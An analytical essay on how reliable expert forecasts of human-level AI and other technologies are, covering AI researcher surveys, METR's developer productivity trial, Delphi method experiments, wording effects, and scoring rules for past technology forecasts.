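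The graduates' answers also look odd together. On average they gave HLMI a 67% chance of arriving by 2038 and a 69% chance by 2068, which leaves only two percentage points for the thirty years between. Many probably hadn't thought carefully about how their three numbers fitted together, though some may sincerely have believed that HLMI would come soon or never.

Developer surveys are much larger, but their questions are mostly about the present. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 84% of respondents were using AI tools in their development work or planned to. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46% in a year, even as more developers started using them. These figures can't be converted into a forecast, because someone can distrust today's tools and still expect much better ones in 2030.

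Questions about the future tend to be too vague to help compare dates. BetaNews' *More than half of developers think AI codes better than humans* describes a survey of 800 senior developers by Clutch, a business-listings company, in which 75% expected AI to transform the industry significantly within five years. Significant transformation could mean anything from better autocomplete to mass redundancies. Devographics' *State of AI 2025* asked developers how strongly they agreed with statements about job security, existential risk and whether AGI has been reached, which doesn't produce dates.

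On the forecasting site Metaculus, 143 users estimated that 17.8% of developers in 2026 would expect AI to eventually replace human programmers completely. This forecast is about a survey result, and so only indirectly about AI. The site lists the ambiguity of "eventually" among the main uncertainties.

### A forecast that researchers could check

A randomised trial in 2025 was more informative than another opinion poll because it compared forecasts by developers and other experts with a measured result. METR, an American non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran the trial to find out how much AI tools sped up experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the 16 developers recruited, who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average.

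The developers listed real tasks from their projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, mostly using the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude models when AI was allowed. The researchers described the experiment to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted its result and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for accuracy.

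| Who estimated the effect of AI | Estimated change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

All three groups predicted that AI would save the developers time, but it slowed them down. The developers missed by 43 percentage points, the machine-learning experts by 57 and the economists by 58. The developers may have been closer because they knew their own projects, but finishing the work barely changed their minds, and they still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

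The developers could still estimate how long individual tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't (1 would be a perfect correlation). They had spent years seeing how long jobs took compared with what they had expected, but they had never been able to do the same job twice, once with AI and once without, so nothing had corrected their beliefs about the difference.

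The outside experts' error was partly understandable. In earlier experiments with simpler tasks, AI had made programmers 21% to 56% faster, and this trial's conditions were unusually hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that an AI assistant could add little. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other kinds of programming or to later tools. The estimate was also imprecise because the trial had only 16 developers, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time.

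METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. Non-response bias causes the same problem in surveys.

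The original developers' forecast of 24% falls well within the new range for that group. It was badly wrong about the tools of early 2025 but might have been roughly right about those available a year later. Other evidence suggests that the 2025 slowdown is out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public code of OpenAI's programming assistant Codex and found that on a small but growing share of days, individual contributors produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The time estimates came from AI models, so they need checking too.

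Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other subgroup, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the sample drew heavily on its staff's professional networks.

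METR looked closely at seven people who claimed on at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. It hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report then. Both figures would still be the respondents' own estimates, since nobody is timing their work.

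### Knowing about AI and knowing how to forecast

Estimating when human-level AI will arrive takes several kinds of knowledge, and each profession has only some of them. Suppose all three are asked when AI will do the bookkeeping for most small firms. An AI researcher can judge whether current methods are likely to overcome the errors that models still make in long calculations. A software engineer knows what happens when a system that worked in a demonstration has to handle ten thousand clients with missing receipts and incompatible bank feeds. A futurist who has studied how earlier office technology spread may know how long firms keep a familiar accountant after a cheaper option appears.

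No futurist, AI researcher or software engineer can answer the whole question from their own experience. An AI researcher may be right about the method but wrong by fifteen years about when firms will adopt it. Predicting when every occupation will be automated takes much more than knowledge of AI, which may be one reason AI researchers have given a much later date for that than for machines that can do every task.

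Turning such knowledge into a good probability is a separate skill. Armstrong and Sotala summarised research showing that experts judge better when the task is repetitive, when it can be divided into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. This part of their paper doesn't depend on the misread column. Predicting human-level AI meets few of these conditions, because its arrival is a single event that hasn't happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same point about today's experts, who understand AI systems but can't have a record of predicting AGI correctly.

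Forecasters can partly make up for this by answering many smaller questions that resolve sooner, such as what score a model will reach on a named test by next December. The results would show AI researchers, engineers and futurists how well calibrated they are. Superforecasters have already been scored this way, and their results on AI questions can now be compared directly with those of AI experts.

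## Do anonymity, feedback and wording change the answers?

A question's wording can change a survey's headline date more than the choice of experts does. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements sound nearly identical. Anonymity and feedback between rounds seem to have smaller effects, but there is less evidence about them, and it is older.

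### What anonymity is meant to achieve

Organisers hide panellists' names from one another mainly to stop people deferring to status. Dalkey wrote in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that how much people talk in a group has very little to do with how much they know.

Anonymity should also make it easier for panellists to change their minds, because nobody can accuse them of backing down. People in Dalkey's experiments did revise their answers, especially when they had started far from the rest of the group. But he had no comparison group that signed its answers, so they might have revised just as often under their own names. Anonymous panellists can also abandon a correct answer without anyone asking why.

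Candour about employers is probably the strongest reason for anonymity today, and the hardest to test. An engineer who thinks her company's safety checks are inadequate may say so only if the company can't trace the remark. Dalkey's experiments didn't test this, because the participants were students estimating things like the number of telephones in Africa, not employees discussing their employers. A proper test would ask employees of AI companies the same questions and have a randomly chosen half sign their names. Some insiders clearly don't need anonymity, since the people Palisade Research interviewed gave their names, but those interviews can't show how many of their colleagues kept quiet.

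### What anonymity costs

Forecasters who answer anonymously don't put their reputations at risk. Dalkey praised anonymous group answers for allowing "a sharing of responsibility that is refreshing", which he thought freed people from their inhibitions. Anonymity could also make them less careful. A consultant who gives a client a careless forecast may lose the client, but if she gives the same forecast to an anonymous panel, readers see only the panel's median.

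Forecasters also find it harder to learn without a record. In one of Dalkey's experiments, the organisers revealed the correct answer after each question, and people's first estimates improved over 20 questions, but the group's median showed no such trend. A panel making forecasts for 2040 can't get this practice unless it also answers questions whose answers will be known sooner.

Organisers could avoid much of this problem by giving each panellist a permanent number and publishing, under that number, how accurate their answers were once the outcomes are known. Readers could then check a panellist's record without employers learning the panellist's name. This requires a panel that stays together for years, so it wouldn't work for a one-off survey or a study like Lancaster's.

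### Questionnaires against meetings

In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) said they ran their atomic bomb study to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. The study can't show whether Delphi makes experts more accurate, because nobody knew the right number.

In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND therefore switched to questions with answers they could look up, such as how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate the answers.

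One experiment compared questionnaires with meetings. Ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. For the questionnaires, they sat in separate cubicles and answered in four rounds. For the discussions, they followed a set procedure and tried to reach a consensus. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion answer was closer on 7. This is weak evidence, because 20 coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about one time in four.

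In a second experiment, 23 people answered alone, answered again after seeing the group's median and quartiles, and answered a third time after discussing the questions in groups of two or three. The table shows how the accuracy of the overall median changed on 20 questions. The last row gives Dalkey's combined result for feedback alone in 11 groups.

| Change | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
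|---|---|---|---|
| After feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| From first answer to last | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| After feedback, 11 groups combined | 89 | 80 | 51 |

Discussion did about as much harm as good, even though the organisers had warned people about the usual problems with meetings.

Dalkey also described a study by Campbell that used real forecasts. Some graduate students used Delphi to predict 16 economic indices, and others used any method they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indices and less accurate for 2. Campbell then had the groups meet and discuss some of the indices. The Delphi groups' forecasts got worse in seven cases out of nine, while the other groups' improved in six out of nine.

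Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the later experiments in 1999. Delphi groups beat a simple average of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured ways of running a group, and they cautioned that laboratory versions of the method differ considerably from the original.

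These comparisons support the Delphi procedure as a whole, and anonymity is only one part of it. People who answered questionnaires also worked alone and in writing, and they didn't have to agree on a single answer. Any of these conditions could have produced the advantage.

### Why agreement can grow faster than accuracy

In Dalkey's 11 groups, feedback changed the median on 140 questions and improved it on 89 of them, or 64%. No group had more medians worsen than improve. Dalkey found the improvement much less dramatic than the narrowing of the answers.

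Part of his explanation was that people who kept their first answers had usually been closer to the truth than people who changed them. Suppose half a group keeps to an average answer of 100, the other half starts at an average of 200, and the true figure is 90. The group's average is 150. If the second half moves to 160 after seeing that average, the group's average falls to 130, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything about the subject.

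This works only if the people who keep their answers know more than the people who change them. That's plausible for facts in an almanac, because someone who half remembers the right number will stick to it. In forecasts of human-level AI, the people who keep their answers may simply be the most stubborn or the most committed to a theory. If they are wrong, the same process will make the group's answer worse.

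How far people moved their answers depended much more on their distance from the group's median than on their distance from the truth. Dalkey called this the "pull of the median". For example, five experts might expect a technology in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2070 and 2125. If each moves halfway towards the median of 2040 after seeing it, the median stays the same, but the gap between the earliest and latest answers shrinks from 95 years to less than 48, so the panel looks twice as sure of itself.

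Agreement is more informative before feedback than after it. Dalkey found that average error in first-round answers rose in proportion to their spread, so groups that agreed closely tended to be more accurate. After feedback, a group's error was larger than the same spread would have suggested in the first round. He concluded that the answers had converged too much. The range of first-round answers is therefore more useful to readers of a Delphi report than the later range, but some reports leave it out.

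Asking people with outlying answers to explain themselves, as Helmer did, didn't help either. Dalkey compared a group that exchanged reasons with one that didn't, and found no gain in accuracy. In another experiment, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse in the rounds that included reasons, but without a control group he couldn't say that the reasons caused the decline.

Findings about almanac questions may not apply to forecasts. Dalkey reported that short-range predictions seemed to behave in much the same way, but he wanted more controlled tests to confirm it. Repeating such tests with forecasts that look decades ahead would take decades.

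### Sackman's attack on Delphi

Sackman's *Delphi Critique* goes further than Dalkey's complaint about convergence, describing the outcome of a conventional Delphi as "manipulated group suggestion" and not real agreement. Sackman also objected that organisers chose their "experts" in ways nobody else could repeat, and that laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable from the experts'. He would have kept Delphi only as an informal exercise for generating ideas, and otherwise replaced it with properly tested questionnaires.

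Defenders of Delphi usually blame bad results on badly run studies, not on the method. This is partly fair, since a carelessly chosen panel would undermine any method. But their defence can be tested only if they say beforehand what a well-run study looks like. Otherwise they can dismiss every failure afterwards as a badly run study.

Dalkey's data partly support both sides. Feedback made the median more accurate more often than it made it less accurate, so Delphi has some value for questions with a factual answer. But most of the changes in people's answers were toward the median, which is very close to what Sackman meant by suggestion. No one can check whether feedback improved accuracy on a question such as the date of human-level AI, so a narrower final range deserves little weight there.

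### Every task and every occupation

The surveys of AI researchers have only one round, so respondents don't see each other's answers. The wording of the questions has had a large effect on the dates they predict. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports two versions of the question about when machines will surpass people at all work.

One version used the strict 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions included instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

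In every survey, respondents have put the date when machines can do all occupations decades later than the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do everything a surgeon does, for example, so the date for all occupations should be about the same as the date for all tasks, or earlier.

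| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts points to two differences between the questions that may help explain the gap. One is that only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a world war or a long economic collapse would have to allow for it when answering about occupations. But this could explain the whole 69-year gap only if respondents thought such a disaster very likely.

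The other difference is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the question about all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and say when that would happen. Someone who has just thought about how hard it would be to automate a nursery teacher's job will probably give a later date for all jobs. The question about tasks didn't follow a similar exercise, so respondents may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one.

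If that's right, the later date might reflect more careful thought, because "every" includes the hardest cases. But a third estimate in the same survey is much closer to the early date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. The projection covers one area at a time and doesn't allow for faster progress, so it can't be used to choose between the two dates.

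Very distant dates also move easily, because a modest change in what people believe can shift them by many years. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came forward by an average of one year, while the date for all tasks came forward by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48. If the estimated chance of an event rises by only half a percentage point a year around the 50% mark, and everyone raises their estimate by ten percentage points, the 50% date comes forward by 20 years.

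### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to happen within three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both forms of the question.

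In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who were asked to name a year gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2040. The answers of those who were asked to name a probability implied a 50% chance by 2057. AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the question rather than the respondents. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same pattern.

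One possible reason is that the wording of the question influences the answer. A person asked about the chance "within ten years" may give a low percentage because ten years sounds soon, while a person asked for the 10% year has to name a year. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both forms. If AI Impacts had used only one, the published date would have been 2040 or 2057, even though the researchers held the same opinions.

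The two forms gave dates 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The choice of form doesn't explain that movement, because AI Impacts used both forms in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Comparing two surveys with identical questions is much safer than relying on either date alone.

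### Three headline dates from five experts

After collecting the answers, the organisers have to combine them into one date. Suppose the five imaginary experts from earlier also each gave the chance that the technology will arrive by 2040 and by 2050.

| Expert | Even odds by | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 60% | 70% |
| B | 2035 | 55% | 65% |
| C | 2040 | 50% | 60% |
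| D | 2070 | 20% | 35% |
| E | 2125 | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 2060 | 39% | 50% |

The five even-odds dates have a mean of 2060 and a median of 2040. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each year gives a pooled distribution that first reaches 50% in 2050. Accurate reports of the same answers could therefore give dates up to 20 years apart, depending on which summary they use.

The mean is the most sensitive to extreme answers. If E changed 2125 to 2325, the mean would rise to 2100 while the median stayed at 2040. Dalkey pointed out that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. But it doesn't reflect how sure people are. In this example, the median is 2040 even though the experts' average chance for that year is only 39%.

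The pooled date depends on how confident each respondent is, and it can be earlier or later than the median. If A and B had given 95% and 90% for 2040, none of the five even-odds dates would have changed, but the average probability for that year would be 53% and the pooled date would be slightly earlier than 2040.

AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers and then averages the curves. This uses more of what people said than a median does, but it adds assumptions. The curves are gamma distributions, which always reach 100% eventually, so they can't represent someone who sees a 30% chance that the event will never happen. They also extend to years that the survey didn't ask about. In 2023, the latest date offered was usually 2073, 50 years ahead, so for respondents who were given dates, a result like 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

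Pooling also shows uncertainty that a list of best guesses leaves out. When Dalkey asked students for a low, middle and high estimate, the pooled distributions were on average three times as wide as the spread of single guesses. He found no clear gain in accuracy. In one group, the peak of the pooled curve was more accurate than the median of the middle estimates on 12 of 20 questions, but in another it was more accurate on 7, less accurate on 10 and tied on 3.

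The confidence interval around the pooled curve was narrower in the 2023 survey than in 2022 because more people answered, which made the estimate of the average more precise. The individual forecasts were still very far apart, so a narrow interval doesn't mean that experts agree.

### What the 2026 review criticised

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published in April 2026, concludes that people should rely little on forecasts of the specific year AGI will arrive. It notes that forecasters have no track record on AGI, and warns that someone well calibrated on next year's test scores may be badly calibrated on a vague event decades away. It also finds no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers compared with superforecasters.

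The review also separates three events that surveys and headlines often treat as one: the first system with a given ability, the use of that ability in ordinary products and workplaces, and a measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Progress may also be uneven, so a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

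The review itself makes errors on these points. It attributes Müller and Bostrom's easier wording, about "most human professions", to the 2023 survey, which makes the 69-year gap look less strange than it is. It also describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were told to disregard adoption. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions look like everyone else's, which came from the misread spreadsheet column. Language models wrote most of the draft, and RAND's researchers, who checked it, state that it isn't a systematic review.

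RAND's researchers have more confidence in the direction of the forecasts, because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat these methods as independent, but warn that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same mistakes. Published surveys may add to this problem. A researcher who answered AI Impacts' questions in December 2024 could easily have read that her colleagues had said 2047 the year before. She would have seen the group's answer before giving her own, like a panellist in the second round of a Delphi survey. AI Impacts could measure the effect by showing the previous date to a random half of its next respondents.

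## How accurate have experts' long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers who checked old technology forecasts have reported hit rates from 14% to 89%. Part of this range comes from differences in who made the forecasts and what they were about, and much of the rest comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a hit.

Weir and colleagues justified their study of computing in 2040 with one of the better results. They noted that 81% of the computing and communications forecasts on a famous 1967 list had come true by 2000, and concluded that forecasting methods are reasonable for planning digital technologies. Only 40% to 50% of the list's forecasts about defence, materials, biotechnology and the environment came true, and 18% of those about aerospace.

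### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

*The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the twentieth century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND. The book drew on about five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn had co-founded.

The check came 35 years later, from Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the record of forecasting for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes how it worked in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds separately rated every item from 1 to 5:

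1. a remarkable prediction that has materialised
2. a good prediction that has materialised
3. not yet
4. just wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. According to Bell Labs' summary of the review, the panel included futurists as well as technologists, so some of the raters came from the forecasters' own profession.

This rule can give odd results because the scale combines whether something happened with how impressive it was to have foreseen it. If five judges rate an item 2 and three rate it 3, the average is about 2.4 and the item fails, although most judges thought it had happened. If four judges rate it 1 and the other four rate it 3, the average is 2 and it passes.

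About 45% of the items passed. The best-rated ones included "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The judges tended to agree about plainly worded items like the satellite broadcasts and to disagree about vague ones like new techniques for keeping physically fit.

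Albright thought the computing forecasts did well because the trends behind them were already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily getting better and cheaper, and anyone who assumed this would continue could work out roughly what would become possible.

The economist John Kay had offered a less flattering explanation a few years earlier, in *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998). The Hudson Institute, he wrote, had expected far more change in materials, transport, medicine and daily life than actually came. Electronics was the one large field that progressed faster than past trends would have predicted. People who expect rapid change everywhere will be right wherever it happens, so Kahn and Wiener could have scored well on computing without knowing that computing was special. They rated both hibernation and business computers "very likely", which supports this explanation.

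### Can one good list support a Delphi study?

Kahn and Wiener based their forecasts on historical trends and combinations of possible developments. They didn't ask a panel to answer in rounds, so their success or failure can't show whether Delphi studies work.

The 81% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasts in one field tend to succeed or fail together. Cheap microchips helped many of the computing forecasts come true, so a high score in that field may reflect one correct judgement about the cost of electronics more than many separate successes.

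Another difference is that the Lancaster forecasts by Weir's panel mainly describe consequences, such as companies cutting corners on safety or people struggling to tell truth from fiction, whereas Kahn and Wiener named things that would exist. Correctly predicting that businesses would use computers is weak evidence that someone can predict how computers will affect politics. The quantum computing forecast is the closest match to the 1967 list.

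The list also can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because it doesn't give a probability for each item. They came closest to giving one when they remarked that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considers two readings of this remark. They may have expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to happen, or they may only have agreed that most of the innovations had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each.

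He prefers the first reading because the book then lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of about 83%, so the hundred "very likely" items should all have been above that.

If they had given every item 90%, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 baseline. On computing and communications alone, it would have been about 0.16. This calculation shows only that they were too confident overall. To find out whether they could tell likely innovations from unlikely ones, someone would have to score the shorter list the same way and see whether fewer of its items came true.

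### Delphi forecasts whose dates have passed

Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study at RAND is a better test of Delphi in principle, but many of its forecasts are hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser quotes several forecasts from 1964 that apparently come from this study, including that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. Whether the second forecast was right depends on what counts as "wide" access, since early computer networks gave access to thousands of people and the internet later gave it to millions and then billions.

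The date ranges also make the forecasts harder to judge. If they cover the middle half of the panel's answers, as Gordon and Helmer's ranges usually did, then about a quarter of the panel expected the data facility after 1991. If it had arrived in 1995, some panellists would have been right even though the date was outside the published range.

The forecast that a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test is easier to judge. The panel's median date was 1990, and no machine could do that even by 2000.

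A smaller study had a design that is easier to score. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes Delphi forecasts from 1981 about mental health care, which Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 30 years later. The forecasters expected nine developments to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Including developments that people expect not to happen is a good idea, because a panel can't then score well by saying yes to everything. But 18 is a small number of forecasts, and someone tossing a coin for each would get 13 or more right about one time in 20.

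Japan's government has surveyed experts about future science and technology roughly every five years since 1971, in one of the longest series of national Delphi studies. Researchers at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which now runs the surveys, have reviewed the older ones and sorted their items into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. People who quote a success rate from these reviews should specify whether it includes partly realised items, since including them can make the rate much higher.

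The TechCast forecasting group has also checked its own forecasts. Kott and Perconti report that its founder, William Halal, found an average error of "+3/-1 years" for forecasts made ten years ahead. That would be very good, but a group's assessment of its own forecasts may be biased.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a military adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on a final score, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

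The result depends on what they did with these scores.

| What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|
| Only forecasts that scored above 0.5 | 73% |
| The average of all the scores | 76% |
| Forecasts that scored 0.5 or more | 81% |
| Any forecast that pointed to a promising area of active research | 89% |

The last measure is far too generous for judging whether a forecast came true. A forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 would have counted as correct, because nuclear fusion has been a promising area of active research since the 1950s.

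The other measures were fairly lenient as well. A technology counted if a finished prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling it, or any country was using it, even experimentally. It could arrive at any time before the deadline. Some forecasts were also quite safe. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and the V-22 Osprey, a military transport with tilting rotors, had first flown in 1989. The judges gave that forecast about half marks.

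In other ways, Kott and Perconti were hard on the forecasters. When a forecast said that a technology might be available if research went well, they dropped the qualifiers and judged it as a prediction that the technology would be available. They also published their results two years before the deadline, when some of the missing technologies still had time to appear.

The study had to leave out statements too vague to judge, so the 76% applies only to the clearer forecasts in its sources. A typical futurist's book also contains many vague ones. The study acknowledges that it didn't count important technologies that nobody predicted, so a forecaster can score 76% and still miss a technology that decides a war.

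As on the 1967 list, computing-related subjects did best. Sensors, cyber warfare and command-and-control systems scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Weapons aimed at visible targets scored only 0.50. The gap between the 0.87 and 0.65 averages is too large to put down to chance, which makes the Lancaster team's optimism about computing forecasts somewhat more reasonable. But these too were forecasts that a device would exist.

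### Which methods and horizons did better

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which took timing into account when judging accuracy, compared forecasts that differed in nine respects, including method, subject and time horizon. Only the method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it missed the actual year of the event by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. A ten-year forecast could be three years early or late, and a twenty-year forecast could be six. Kott and Perconti give the success rates from that study as 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones, even though the rule allowed longer forecasts larger errors.

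Kott and Perconti contrast the 14% with their own 76%, but the two figures measure accuracy differently. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a robot scout vehicle for 2020, and an army fielded one in 2005. Kott and Perconti's rule counts this as a success because the vehicle existed by 2020. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, it's a failure because the vehicle came 15 years early and the limit is seven and a half. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% doesn't cover the horizon that Kott and Perconti studied.

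Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. For example, if a sensor costs 16 times too much for ordinary cars and its price has been halving every two years, we can extrapolate that it will be cheap enough in eight years. An expert may be more useful for judging whether carmakers would want the sensor at all.

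However, the share of the experts' forecasts that have come true can only rise as the years pass, because predicted events that haven't happened yet may still happen, and those that have happened can't be undone. Experts who predict sensible things without much idea of the date will therefore look better the later their forecasts are checked.

The same problem affects a more encouraging finding, that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Nobody can say how many years late an event is until it happens. If the comparison left out events that still hadn't happened, it also left out some of the most over-optimistic forecasts.

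The team behind this work later extended it. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the original study had 310 verified forecasts and the extension had 1,055. The analysts began the extension with 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and kept fewer than half. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, but the analysts couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate. Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-guess comparison convincing, because it's hard to say what a random guess about a new technology would be.

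| Forecasts | Who made them | Years ahead | Number | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000* list, checked by Albright | Two authors | 33 | 100 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mental health care, 1981 | Delphi participants | 30 | 18 | Event happened or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Military technology, checked by Kott and Perconti | Five published sources | 20 to 30 | 81 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with part marks | 73% to 81% |
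| Technology forecasts, checked by Fye and colleagues | Many published sources | Up to about 20 | 310 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38% to 39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |

### It happened, but ten years late

Suppose that in 1975 an expert listed 20 technologies and predicted that each would arrive in 2000. Four arrived before 1993, six between 1993 and 2000, three between 2001 and 2007, and three around 2010. The other four never arrived.

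| Judging rule | Hits out of 20 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived in 2000 or the seven years before | 6 | 30% |
| Arrived within 30% of the horizon (1993 to 2007) | 9 | 45% |
| Arrived by 2000 | 10 | 50% |
| Arrived by 2000, with half a mark for arriving late | 13 | 65% |
| Arrived at any time | 16 | 80% |

An honest reviewer could defend any of these scoring rules, and nobody in the example disagrees about what happened. Each of the three technologies that came ten years late counts for zero under three of the rules, half a mark under one, and a full mark under the last.

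Whether a technology's late arrival matters depends on who is using the forecast. A city that stopped training bus drivers because of a forecast of driverless buses would be in serious trouble if the buses came ten years late. The same delay might not matter much to a student deciding whether to pursue a career in driverless vehicles.

Real forecasts raise the same problem. Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and passed 380 around 2005. A strict judge would mark the forecast wrong, but it was right under the 30% rule with a few years to spare, and most people would probably call it impressive.

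The futurist Andy Hines, who runs the University of Houston's foresight programme, was surprised by how badly Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts had done, so he marked them himself. He tried to be tough, and judged that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close, which he counted as misses. Counting the close ones as hits would have raised the score to 74%, and giving them half marks would have raised it to about 62%.

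Hines also reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67% on their own forecasts, and that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Kurzweil and Luu may have graded different sets of predictions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

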